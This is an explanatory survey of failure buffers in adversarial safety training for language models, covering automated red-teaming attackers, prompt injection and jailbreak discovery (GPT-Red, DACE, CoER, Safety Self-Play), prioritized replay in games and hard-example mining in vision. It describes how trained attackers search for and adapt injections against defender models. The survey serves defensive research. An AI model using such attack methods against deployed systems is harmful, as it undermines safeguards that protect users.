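# Replay buffers of discovered failures in adversarial safety training

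## What is a failure buffer, and why would training keep one?

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on inputs chosen to make it fail. For language models, these inputs are mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply with a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in something the model reads, often a web page or the output of a tool, to divert it from its task. Finding such inputs takes work, and a model that has learned to resist one may later fail on it again. Some training methods therefore keep a failure buffer, which stores cases the model failed on so that they can be used again in training. Researchers also call it a replay pool, an experience pool or an archive.

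### The training loop

The attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. It can be a person, a search procedure or, in most recent work, another language model. The attacker proposes an input, and the model in training, called the defender, answers. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, decides whether the answer is a failure. The training algorithm then changes the defender's weights to make such failures less likely, so the next pass runs against a slightly different defender. In many systems the attacker is trained too, with a reward for each failure it causes.

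OpenAI ran the largest documented version of this loop to build GPT-Red, a model that finds prompt injections, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one iteration. The system draws a task and one of several defenders, picks a spot where an outsider could plausibly insert text (usually one tool's output), and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a key. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and the system discards those trial runs. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules. The defender then resumes its task from the point of the attack and is rewarded both for resisting and for finishing the job. Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behavior more likely, updates both models.

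To state the loop's objective, let θ be the defender's weights, g a harmful goal, A(g) the set of inputs the attacker could use to pursue g, and y the defender's answer to an input x. J(x, y) equals 1 when the judge labels y a failure.

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{x \in A(g)} \Pr\big(J(x,y)=1\big)\Big], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

The objective is to find the weights that minimize the average probability of failure across goals, given the worst input the attacker could send for each goal. A defender that refuses everything would score perfectly, so practical versions also penalize over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

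Nobody can compute the inner maximum, because the space of possible prompts is far too large, so training approximates it with the worst input the attacker has found. One reason to keep old attacks is that the worst input for the current defender may be one that the attacker found a thousand steps ago and no longer proposes. Adding old attacks to the candidates can only bring the estimate closer to the true maximum.

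Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, put the same concern into the defender's objective. DACE is a method that trains an attacker and a defender together, and its ideal objective adds a penalty for forgetting. For attacks that beat the defender at an earlier step t₀, they take the attack success rate (ASR, the share of attempts that produce a failure) at the present step t and subtract the rate at t₀:

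$$F(t_0,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x) - \mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

H is the set of those earlier successful attacks, and the penalty grows with the largest F over all earlier steps. F can miss a relapse. Suppose an attack always works at step 100, never works at step 200 and always works again at step 300. The defender learned to resist it and then lost the ability completely, yet F between steps 100 and 300 is zero because the attack's success rate was already at its maximum at step 100. Catching that relapse would require comparing the defender's current performance with its best past performance. Yu and colleagues treat the full problem as intractable and approximate it with a buffer, mixing new attacks with stored ones in each training batch.

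### What can go into the buffer

At minimum, a useful buffer stores the prompt. When the prompt is sampled again, the current defender generates a new answer and the judge scores it, so the update is based on the defender's current behavior.

A buffer can also keep the old answer, but training on that answer is a different operation because earlier weights produced it. In reinforcement learning, earlier weights are a different policy (a rule for turning situations into actions), so an update on the old answer encourages or discourages things the current model might never write. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual correction, importance sampling, which weights each old sample by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This removes the bias, but the ratios can vary so much that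 learning becomes unstable. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. In a 200-token answer, making every token 2% less likely drops the weight below 0.02, while making every token 2% more likely raises it above 50.

Most reinforcement learning on language models avoids the problem by generating new answers, taking a few update steps on them and throwing them away. As Yang and colleagues point out, generating a new answer takes only some computation by the model, whereas a robot has to act in the world. This is a strong reason for a failure buffer to store prompts, since finding the prompt was the hard part. In supervised fine-tuning, however, which trains a model to copy written answers, a stored prompt is of no use until somebody supplies a good answer.

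Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, need a fuller record. An injection appears partway through a task, so replaying it means restoring the conversation, files and tool outputs up to that point. The complete record of messages, tool calls and results is called a trajectory, and *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains on trajectories. Its attacker gets several chances within one task and adjusts each injection to what the defender did after the previous one. A recording of such an attack soon becomes outdated, because if a newer defender reacts differently to the first injection, the recorded second injection no longer fits what the defender did.

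A saved attacker does not have this weakness, since it can respond to what the current defender does. Zhang and colleagues keep frozen copies of earlier attackers as historical opponents, and frozen copies of earlier defenders for the attacker to practice on. A saved attacker preserves a general tendency, but it isn't guaranteed to reproduce a particular attack that worked, and running it takes far more compute than reading a stored attack from a file.

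A strategy is broader than a single prompt but narrower than a whole attacker. DACE labels every stored prompt with one of 120 strategies, each combining one of 12 categories of harm with one of 10 styles of attack. A strategy can produce many new prompts of its type, but each needs testing before it counts as a failure.

### From insertion to eviction

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest full life cycle. In its method, Safety Self-Play, one model plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (complete compliance with the harmful request). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4 and the attacker's is 1 minus that, so any gain for one role is a loss for the other.

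A prompt enters the defender's buffer when the defender's reward falls below 0.5. The buffer stores that reward and uses it to set a priority, which determines how likely the prompt is to be replayed. A lower reward or fewer past replays raises the priority. Replay begins once the buffer holds more than one batch of eight prompts. When a prompt is replayed, the current model answers it again and the new reward replaces the old one. If the new reward is at least 0.5, the prompt is evicted, or removed from the buffer. The buffer stayed small, growing to about 80 prompts by roughly step 75 and then leveling off. By the end, only a few of the earliest failures were still in it.

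A score of 3 gives a reward of exactly 0.5, which is the buffer's threshold. An answer with that score therefore never adds its prompt to the buffer, and it removes the prompt if it is already there. But when Wang and colleagues measure ASR, they count a score of 3 as a successful attack, so their buffer discards as solved some cases that their own evaluation would count as failures. A slightly higher threshold would fix this.

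Chance is a more serious difficulty, because a language model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it a minute later. DACE therefore keeps running counts of how often each case's attack has succeeded (s) and failed (f), and estimates the case's danger as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). At the start of every round it shrinks both counts, by a tenth by default, so that old evidence gradually loses weight. It evicts a case only when the estimate is below 0.45 and s + f exceeds 2.

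For example, suppose the attacker finds a role-play prompt that gets the defender to write a phishing message half the time. For simplicity, suppose also that each re-test consists of one answer.

- **Round 1.** The defender complies. Both methods store the prompt. DACE's counts are 1 and 0, and its estimate is 0.67.
- **Round 2.** The counts shrink to 0.9 and 0. The prompt comes up again and the defender happens to refuse. Safety Self-Play records a perfect reward and evicts the case. In DACE the counts become 0.9 and 1 and the estimate falls to 0.49, which is too high, on too little evidence, for eviction.
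- **Round 3.** The counts shrink to 0.81 and 0.9. The defender complies this time, the estimate climbs back to 0.60, and training has another chance to correct the weakness. Under Safety Self-Play the prompt is no longer there, and the weakness goes unnoticed until the attacker stumbles on it again.

If the defender had also refused in round 3, DACE would have evicted the prompt too, with an estimate of 0.38 on counts totaling 2.71. If the failure rate stays at one half and the prompt comes up in both later rounds, the single-test rule has a 3/4 chance of evicting it by the end of round 3, and the counting rule has a 1/4 chance. The counting rule's drawback is that the buffer keeps replaying cases the defender has actually solved. A case that is never re-tested also stays in the buffer, because as its counts shrink, its estimate moves toward 0.5 but not past it.

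### Attacks to resist and attacks to imitate

The buffer described so far belongs to the defender and stores attacks it should learn to resist. An attacker can also keep a buffer, in which the attacks that count as mistakes for the defender are kept as good examples. Confusing the two kinds of buffer makes the literature hard to follow.

The contrast is clearest in CoER, where the attacker and defender each learn from their own side's successes. Before the two models start training against each other, Zhang and colleagues train the attacker to imitate 3,995 successful multi-turn attack conversations. At the end, they train the defender on 5,760 trajectories in which stronger teacher models completed their tasks safely, many of them under attack by saved attackers.

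Safety Self-Play gives its attacker a buffer of failures instead. When the attacker cannot break the defender, the method stores the harmful goal without the failed prompt, so that the attacker can try the goal again from scratch. In DACE, both models share one archive. The defender replays attacks from it, while the attacker earns a bonus for using strategies that are scarce in it, at half weight when the attack fails. As a side effect of this sharing, once the defender has mastered a strategy and those prompts leave the archive, the strategy becomes scarce again and the attacker has an incentive to return to it.

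### Where the idea comes from

Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay by 1991, in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, and gave a fuller account in 1992, in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. The learner in the 1992 paper was a simulated creature that looked for food and avoided enemies on a 25-by-25 grid. Ordinary methods used each experience once and threw it away, which Lin thought wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to collect. After each game the creature replayed between 4 and 12 of its last 100 games, with a preference for recent ones. Lin's store held all recent games, good or bad. The practice of keeping only mistakes came separately, from computer vision. In the 1990s Sung and Poggio were training a face detector and could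 not collect examples of everything that is not a face. They ran the half-trained detector on random images, added whatever it wrongly took for a face to the training set, trained again and repeated the process. They called this bootstrapping, and Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, trained a neural network the same way. A failure buffer for a language model combines replay with keeping only mistakes, and an attacker supplies the inputs instead of random images.

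Lin noted that replay requires the laws of the learner's environment to stay fixed or change slowly, since otherwise old experience becomes irrelevant or harmful. Adversarial training seems to violate this condition, but more for the attacker than for the defender. The right response to a stored jailbreak doesn't change from month to month, so the defender can still learn from old prompts even when their priorities are out of date. The attacker's environment is the defender, which changes with every update, so an attack it learned to imitate in round 1 may be worthless by round 10.

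### Reasons for keeping one, and worries

The first reason to keep a buffer is that finding failures can take a lot of computation. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs on finished base models, and even a small research attacker may query the defender many times for each success. Deleting those failures after one update repeats the waste Lin described, on a larger scale.

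Failures also become scarce as training works. In DACE, when attacker and defender came from the same round, the attacker succeeded on only 1.56 to 3.44% of test behaviors. This scarcity makes learning harder because widely used algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt and learn from the differences in reward. If each of eight answers has an independent 2% chance of being a failure, 85% of such groups contain no failure at all, and a group of identical refusals has no differences in safety reward to learn from. Stored attacks, selected because they have recently succeeded, restore some of those differences to the batch. The remaining reason to keep a buffer is forgetting, which here means that the model fails again on an attack it had learned to resist. An attacker that has switched to new methods no longer tests the old ones, so without stored cases a relapse could go unnoticed.

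However, training on a buffer of past failures risks overfitting. Wallace and colleagues argue that sets of known attacks are small enough for models to learn their specific patterns while remaining vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which adjust to the particular defender they face. Consistent with this, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust than defenders trained alone on static attacks. Training with a buffer falls between these two conditions, and it gets closer to training on a fixed attack set as the buffer takes in fewer new cases. Lin had earlier noticed a version of this problem. If an action brings a severe penalty 80% of the time, it will look harmless to a learner that keeps replaying an occasion when it went unpunished.

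Training can also stagnate, continuing without improving robustness even though there are more failures to find. Yu and colleagues describe attackers that settle on a few successful patterns, and a buffer filled by such an attacker holds many examples of those same patterns. Mistakes by the judge can also take up space in the buffer. If the judge wrongly flags a sensible answer every time, the case looks permanently unsolved, keeps a high priority and never meets the condition for eviction.

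Priorities also become outdated. The buffer updates a case's score only when that case is tested, so the score can reflect an earlier version of the defender. Training on one role-play attack may teach the defender to resist twenty similar ones, but all twenty keep their old high scores until they are retested. The reverse error is harder to notice because cases with low scores are rarely tested, so it may take a while to detect that the defender has started failing on one again.

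## What has reinforcement learning found about replaying surprising cases?

The idea of prioritizing cases in failure buffers comes from reinforcement learning on video games, where researchers have tested for a decade whether some stored experiences should be replayed more often than others. The standard alternative, uniform replay, draws every stored experience with equal probability and has proved hard to outperform.

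### Surprise as a priority

In most of this work the buffer stores transitions. A transition is one step of play: the situation, the action the agent took, the reward it received and the situation that followed. The agent also keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s. One step later it can check that estimate, and the gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

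$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation and γ, a number no larger than 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent expected 2 points from a move, then earned 1 point and now expects 5 more. With γ = 1, the error is 1 + 5 − 2 = 4, so the move turned out 4 points better than predicted.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) used the size of the temporal-difference error, whatever its sign, as each transition's priority. The paper motivated this choice with a toy problem in which an agent must choose correctly between two actions many times in a row. One wrong choice ends the game, and the only reward comes after the last correct choice. With 16 choices, one sequence in 65,536 succeeds. A buffer holding every sequence once contains about 131,000 transitions, only one of which carries a reward. Uniform replay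 uses nearly all its updates on transitions from which the agent can't yet learn anything. Replaying the transition with the largest error first cut the number of updates needed by orders of magnitude.

Schaul and colleagues expected that always replaying the transition with the largest error would work poorly on harder problems. Their system updates a transition's error only when it replays that transition, because rechecking a million of them would take too much computation. If a transition has a small error on its first visit, the buffer may therefore discard it before it is replayed again. Random rewards also cause large errors that the system can't learn from. And because errors shrink slowly in a neural network, the system keeps replaying the same few transitions, which makes overfitting more likely.

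Their remedy was to draw at random, with better odds for larger errors:

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i, and the small constant ε keeps it above zero. The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling. Replay is uniform when α = 0, and larger values favor big errors more. A second version replaces the error with 1 divided by the transition's rank by error size, so that one unusually large error cannot dominate sampling. New transitions enter at the highest current priority, which makes an early replay likely.

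Uneven drawing has a side effect. The agent is trying to learn averages, and if it sees surprising transitions too often, its averages come out wrong. Schaul and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by a weight:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

N is the number of stored transitions. At β = 1 the weights cancel the uneven drawing completely, and at β = 0 they do nothing. These are importance weights, like the ones that correct for answers written by an older model, but here they correct only for how often the buffer offers a case. The system then divides all weights by the largest, so that they can only shrink an update. For a buffer of three transitions with errors of 4, 1 and 0.1 (ignoring ε), the numbers are:

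| TD error | Share of draws, α = 1 | Share of draws, α = 0.6 | Weight at α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Weight at α = 0.6, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 65% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 7% | 1 | 1 |

With full correction, the agent replays the surprising transition about nine times as often as the dull one, but each step it takes on that transition is smaller by the same factor. On average it learns the same thing as it would under uniform replay, but it approaches the difficult case in many small steps, which helps because one large step can damage a neural network. Schaul and colleagues started β, the strength of the correction, at 0.4 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, reasoning that some bias does little harm while everything is still changing. In a side experiment on a few games, full correction from the start slowed early learning but reduced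 the risk of settling too soon on a poor strategy.

### Results on Atari games

The main test used Atari games, with agents that learned from the screen image. The buffer held the latest million transitions, and the agent drew 32 of them after every four new ones, so each transition was replayed eight times on average. Schaul and colleagues kept the same network and buffer but changed the rule for drawing transitions. Because large errors produce large updates, they also cut the size of each learning step to a quarter.

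The rank-based version raised the median score of DQN, the standard agent of the time, from 48% to 106% across 49 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. It beat DQN on 41 of those games. The gain over Double DQN, a stronger agent, was smaller. Across 57 games, the median rose from 111% to 128% with error-based priorities and to 113% with rank-based ones. Learning speed improved more clearly, since the error-based version matched Double DQN's best results after 38% of the training time. However, each game's score comes from a single training run, and repeated runs on selected games varied a lot.

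### When later tests found a benefit

Enlarging a replay buffer normally means that it both holds more transitions and keeps them longer. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) varied these separately on 14 Atari games, using Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with several improvements, including prioritized replay. The standard buffer held a million transitions, the oldest of which were 250,000 updates old. Letting the oldest data reach 2.5 million updates without changing the buffer's size cut the median score by 57%. Storing ten times as many transitions without changing the age limit raised it by 18%.

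Part of that advantage came from more fresh play. All agents made the same number of updates, so using a bigger buffer required more play, and using a buffer with more recent data required ten times as much. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare, agents instead did worse when the buffer kept only recent data, apparently because they no longer found the reward at all.

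Fedus and colleagues found that adding prioritized replay to DQN did not let it benefit from a buffer ten times larger, while Rainbow benefited even without prioritized replay. The difference came from n-step returns, a technique that checks a prediction after several steps of play instead of one.

Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, went back to a problem that should suit prioritized replay perfectly, a row of 50 positions with a reward only at the far end. When the task was to predict the value of each position under fixed random behavior, and the learner stored a separate number for every position, all the prioritized versions learned faster than uniform replay. With a neural network the advantage shrank, and the simplest version got worse before it got better, probably because the network saw the rewarded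 step so often that it overestimated nearby positions too, which gave them large errors and caused them to be replayed more often. When the agent also had to choose its own actions, no prioritized version beat uniform replay. Panahi and colleagues also averaged out random noise in the errors before using them as priorities, but this gave no consistent advantage either, so noise is probably not the main problem.

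*Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pan, Mei and colleagues, 2020) explains mathematically why prioritized replay learns quickly at first but gives disappointing results later. When a model is trained to minimize squared error, the update from each example is proportional to its error e. If examples are also drawn in proportion to |e|, with no correction for the uneven sampling, the average update from each becomes proportional to |e|·e. Uniform sampling would give the same update if the model minimized cubed absolute error instead. Prioritizing by error therefore amounts to changing the objective to one that penalizes large errors more and small ones less.

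This predicts fast progress early in training and slow progress near the end. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a thousand training cases all start with an error of 2. With equal learning rates, the cubic objective reaches an average error of about 0.57 no later than the squared one. Working through their equations shows that the break-even point is almost exactly 0.57, and that the squared objective reaches any lower error sooner.

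The equivalence also requires up-to-date priorities for every example, which a real buffer doesn't have. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of outdated priorities by training a small network to fit a curve that wiggles quickly on one half and slowly on the other. Prioritized drawing worked clearly better when they recomputed all the priorities after every update than when they refreshed only the examples just drawn. Refreshing only those examples, which is the usual procedure, did worse than using no priorities at all. Refreshing everything also helped an agent on Mountain Car, a standard control task. Cutting the training set to 400 examples removed much of the advantage even with fresh priorities, because priorities can only change how often the examples already in the buffer are drawn.

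To get around both limits, Pan and colleagues generated new training cases instead of relying only on stored ones. Their method starts from a situation, repeatedly nudges it in the direction that increases the current model's error, and trains on the result. This is close to what an attacker does to a defender. Across four small control tasks, the method consistently beat prioritized replay, which sometimes failed to beat even uniform replay. However, the main comparison gave the new method a perfect simulator of each task.

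The most recent evidence comes from *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, in which Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots while varying the number of stored transitions the agent drew per step of new experience. Favoring recent data made little difference when replay was plentiful, since uniform replay reached the recent data anyway, but it helped more as replay became scarcer. The study also compared three methods that favored recent data equally on average. The one that drew from the narrowest part of the buffer did worse than uniform replay, and the one that spread its draws most widely did best. These experiments mostly tested a preference for recent cases, so they are only indirect evidence about a preference for errors, but they fit the older results. A strong preference for a few cases is risky, and a mild one is most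 useful when the training run can revisit each case only a few times.

### Replaying whole levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) stores game levels for the current agent to play again, instead of transitions, which record what an earlier agent did. It works in games that generate levels from a number, called a seed, so the buffer only has to keep the seed, a score and the time the level was last played. The score is the average gap between the return the agent predicted during its last attempt and the return it obtained.

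A high score tends to mark levels at the edge of the agent's ability. The score is highest on levels where the agent sometimes succeeds, and low on levels it always wins or always loses, because it predicts those outcomes correctly. In maze games with known difficulty grades, the method chose steadily harder levels during training, even though it had no access to the grades.

These scores go stale as the agent learns, so Jiang and colleagues mix two ways of choosing a level:

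$$P_{\text{replay}}(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/T}} + \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

The left-hand term gives more weight to levels with high scores, with rank 1 for the highest, and the temperature T sets how strongly. The right-hand term gives more weight to stale levels, meaning those the agent hasn't played recently. Here c is the number of episodes played so far, and C is the episode at which the agent last played level i. The coefficient ρ is the share of draws made by staleness. If three levels were last played 1, 9 and 90 episodes ago, the third gets 90% of the staleness draws. At ρ = 0.1, it therefore has at least a 9% chance of being drawn next, even if its score is the lowest.

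The staleness term matters more than you would expect from ρ = 0.1, because the best setting for T was also 0.1. This makes the exponent 1/T equal to 10, so the top-ranked level takes about 99.9% of the score-based draws. Without the staleness term, the agent would play almost only that level until its score fell below the next one's, and nearly all the other scores would not be updated.

Jiang and colleagues tested Prioritized Level Replay on Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones, with ten runs per game. On a scale where training on uniformly drawn levels gives an average score of 100%, Prioritized Level Replay reached 128%, with statistically significant gains on 10 games. Adding it to UCB-DrAC, a method that varies the game's images during training, raised that method's score from 130% to 176%.

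Choosing levels only by score did considerably worse than sampling them uniformly, and so did choosing only by staleness. The score result is easier to explain, because choosing only by score leaves many scores not updated. The staleness result is odd, because choosing by staleness visits levels almost evenly, much as uniform sampling does.

For games with an unlimited supply of levels, Jiang and colleagues kept a buffer of fixed size. A new level replaced the one least likely to be replayed if the new level had a higher score. On one of two maze tasks, buffer size hardly mattered. On the other, smaller buffers gave worse results, and a buffer of 500 levels did no better than sampling at random from the full supply.

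### What carries over to safety training

A stored prompt resembles a level much more than a transition. When a language model writes, the next situation is the text so far plus one more token, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a single stored transition contains no information about how the environment responds. They also note that most current training methods for language models don't use a value estimate, which leaves no TD error to use as a priority. But replaying a prompt works the same way as replaying a level, because the current defender makes a fresh attempt. In *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, Fatemi (2026) likewise sets priorities for whole problems. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary prioritized replay of old answers made language models worse.

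Surprise and failure are different quantities, however, and most failure buffers rank by failure. Suppose a defender fails on a prompt with probability p, earning 0 for a failure and 1 for a safe answer, and a value estimate correctly predicts the average reward, 1 − p. The expected size of the error is then 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5 when the defender fails half the time and is only 0.095 when the defender fails 95% or 5% of the time. A buffer that ranks by surprise would rank the 95% case low, while Safety Self-Play, which gives the highest priority to the lowest reward, would rank it near the top. The high ranking makes sense for safety, because an attack that nearly always works is the most dangerous one in the buffer. But if training compares eight answers to that prompt, about two-thirds of the groups will contain no safe answer to learn from. The Atari and Procgen results support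 ranking by surprise but provide little evidence about ranking by danger.

Randomness also has different effects in games and in safety training. A random reward in a game keeps causing prediction errors however well the agent plays. A defender may randomly refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next, but this randomness comes from its own choice of words. Training can remove it, so such a case is worth replaying repeatedly. A judge that scores the same answer differently on different days is more like the random rewards that worried Schaul and colleagues. They suggested ranking cases by how much the error has changed since the last replay, so that cases with nothing to learn would rank lower. In their early trials this did no better than ranking by the size of the error, but those games contained little randomness.

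The correction weights are harder to apply to a failure buffer. In a game, they restore the mix of situations the agent collected. A failure buffer contains whatever the attacker happened to find, so there is no particular reason to treat its fully corrected average as the right objective. Adversarial training also aims to improve worst-case behavior, and the cubic objective described by Pan and colleagues moves closer to that aim. Leaving out the correction may therefore be reasonable, as long as the training batches also contain enough harmless requests. The overestimation that Panahi and colleagues saw around the rewarded step is analogous to a defender replaying one attack so often that it starts refusing harmless prompts that resemble it.

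Prioritized replay might also help when an attacker uses some methods much more often than others. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images for five of the ten digits. Choosing images by their most recent error brought the model's performance close to that of a model trained using information about which digits were rare, because errors on rare digits shrank more slowly. Prioritization might similarly help a model learn from a buffer with a thousand role-play attacks and ten attacks in an unusual encoding. It would not help with encoded attacks if the buffer contained none, which is the coverage problem again.

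The staleness term is the easiest part to adopt. Safety Self-Play uses 80 prompts and batches of eight, so reserving a tenth of the draws for the least recently tested prompts would retest each one about once every 100 batches, whatever its recorded score. These retests would take little compute and would correct outdated priorities, whether too high or too low.

The main weakness of the comparison with games is that a game does not respond to an agent's improvement by looking for its weaknesses, as an attacker does. An Atari agent only sees new parts of the game as it improves. An attacker's successes also become rare as the defender improves, which makes late safety training more like Montezuma's Revenge, where old data was worth keeping, than like a typical Atari game. The Procgen gains are the most relevant evidence for safety because the agents faced levels they had not trained on, but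 the same generator produced the training and test levels. At best, the gains suggest that replay could help a defender resist new variants of familiar attacks, but an adaptive attacker can also try different kinds of attack.

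## When does training on the hardest examples help, and when does it hurt?

Prioritized replay changes how often training returns to a stored case. Computer vision researchers started with the earlier step of choosing which cases to store. Sung and Poggio's bootstrapping added a face detector's false alarms to its training set, which was useful in practice but had no guarantee. A 2010 version had one, but failure buffers meet almost none of the conditions it requires.

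### A cache with a convergence proof

Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, trained a detector that scores windows of an image by how much they resemble an object such as a bicycle. One image can supply 100,000 background windows, far too many to train on together, so they kept a small cache of useful ones. The simpler form of their training problem minimizes

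$$L_D(\beta)=\tfrac12\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i\in D}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i f_\beta(x_i)\big)$$

Here D is the training set, β is the model's weights, f is the score of a window, and y is +1 for an object and −1 for background. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much errors matter. A background window that scores −1.4 adds no loss and counts as easy. One that scores −0.6 counts as hard even though the detector rejects it correctly, because it lies within the margin of 1. A background window with a positive score is misclassified and also counts as hard.

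The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train the model to its optimum on the cache.
2. Look for hard examples in the full training set. If the cache already contains all of them, stop.
3. Remove easy examples from the cache.
4. Add new hard examples (at least one) and return to step 1.

Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that this loop always stops and produces exactly the same model as training on the full set. When it stops, every example outside the cache has zero loss, so the model's loss on the full set equals its loss on the cache. No other weights can do better on the full set, because extra examples can only add loss. Removing easy examples leaves the minimum loss unchanged, while adding a hard one raises it, so the same cache never occurs twice. The loop must therefore stop, because a finite set has finitely many subsets.

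The proof requires a fixed, finite training set and a strictly convex objective, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training must reach that point each time, and the search must cover the whole set. Even the 2010 detector did not meet all these conditions. It had to estimate where the parts of each object were, and its objective was convex only once those estimates were fixed. For practical reasons, Felzenszwalb and colleagues also ran a set number of rounds instead of waiting for convergence.

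An attacker that keeps generating new inputs can never cover the whole set of possible prompts. Even with a length limit of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts. If one attacker stops finding failures, others may still exist that it can't find, so the loop has no reliable signal to stop.

Losing convexity matters most for eviction. With a convex objective, removing an easy example from the cache is safe because it doesn't move the minimum, and because step 2 will find the example in the full training set if it becomes hard again. A neural network's objective has many low points, and later updates can move the weights to one where an evicted attack works again. Archiving evicted prompts and retesting some of them would restore part of the protection. The margin is also worth copying, and DACE's repeated tests before eviction come closer to it than Safety Self-Play's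 single test.

### Selecting hard examples or reweighting all of them

The 2010 loop was impractical for deep networks, which learn through hundreds of thousands of small updates, because pausing to search between updates would take too long. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) fitted the loop into a single update. Their method takes two images with about 4,000 candidate regions, runs the current network on all of them, and trains on the 128 with the highest loss. The network often makes the same mistake on overlapping regions, so before choosing the 128, the method discards any region that heavily overlaps one with a higher loss.

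Training on selected hard regions raised the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark and from 65.7 to 69.8 on the 2012 benchmark. On the harder COCO benchmark, average precision rose from 19.7 to 22.6. Shrivastava and colleagues also trained on large batches of 2,048 regions without selecting hard ones. With a retuned learning rate, this scored 68.7 on the 2007 benchmark, below the 69.9 reached with selection, so the gain from selection did not come only from showing the network more regions. Searching for hard regions raised the time per update from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds.

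Part of this success depends on recomputing the loss of every candidate at each update, which keeps the priorities current. If training neglects one type of object, the loss on those objects rises until the method selects them. A failure buffer would have to generate and judge an answer to every stored prompt before each update to get the same benefit. Removing near-duplicates is easier to copy and would keep twenty rewordings of one role-play attack from filling a batch.

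Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every example and changed its weight instead. Their detector trains on all of the roughly 100,000 locations it considers in an image, using the loss

$$FL(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss. At γ = 2, which worked best, an example with p = 0.9 has 100 times less loss than usual, while one with p at or below 0.5 has at most 4 times less.

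Suppose an image has 100,000 easy background locations, where the model gives the correct class a probability of p = 0.99, and 100 hard ones, where p = 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the easy locations make up 81% of the total loss, although the model has little left to learn from them. Under focal loss with γ = 2, their share falls to about 0.05%.

Lin and colleagues compared focal loss with nine settings of online hard example mining on the same object detector. Focal loss reached an average precision of 36.0 on COCO, while mining scored between 24.0 and 32.8 depending on its settings. One difference is that mining completely discards easy examples, while focal loss gives them a small weight. A failure buffer could likewise keep solved attacks at low weight instead of evicting them. This would add more compute than it does in vision, however, because a detector scores all locations in one pass,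 while a language model has to write a separate answer to each prompt.

Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are bad data. Focusing on large errors is reasonable when people have marked the objects by hand and the main problem is too many easy background examples, but less reasonable when many of the hardest examples have wrong labels.

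### When the hardest cases break training

Choosing the hardest examples can cause trouble even with correct labels. FaceNet, a face recognition system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) describe in *FaceNet*, turns each photograph into 128 numbers, so that photographs of the same person end up close together. It learns from triplets: an anchor photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. The loss for one triplet is

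$$\ell=\max\big(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\alpha\big)$$

where d is the squared distance between two outputs and α is a margin, set to 0.2. The hardest choice of n is the stranger whose output is closest to the anchor's. Schroff and colleagues found that training on these could collapse the model early on, so that it gave the same output for every face.

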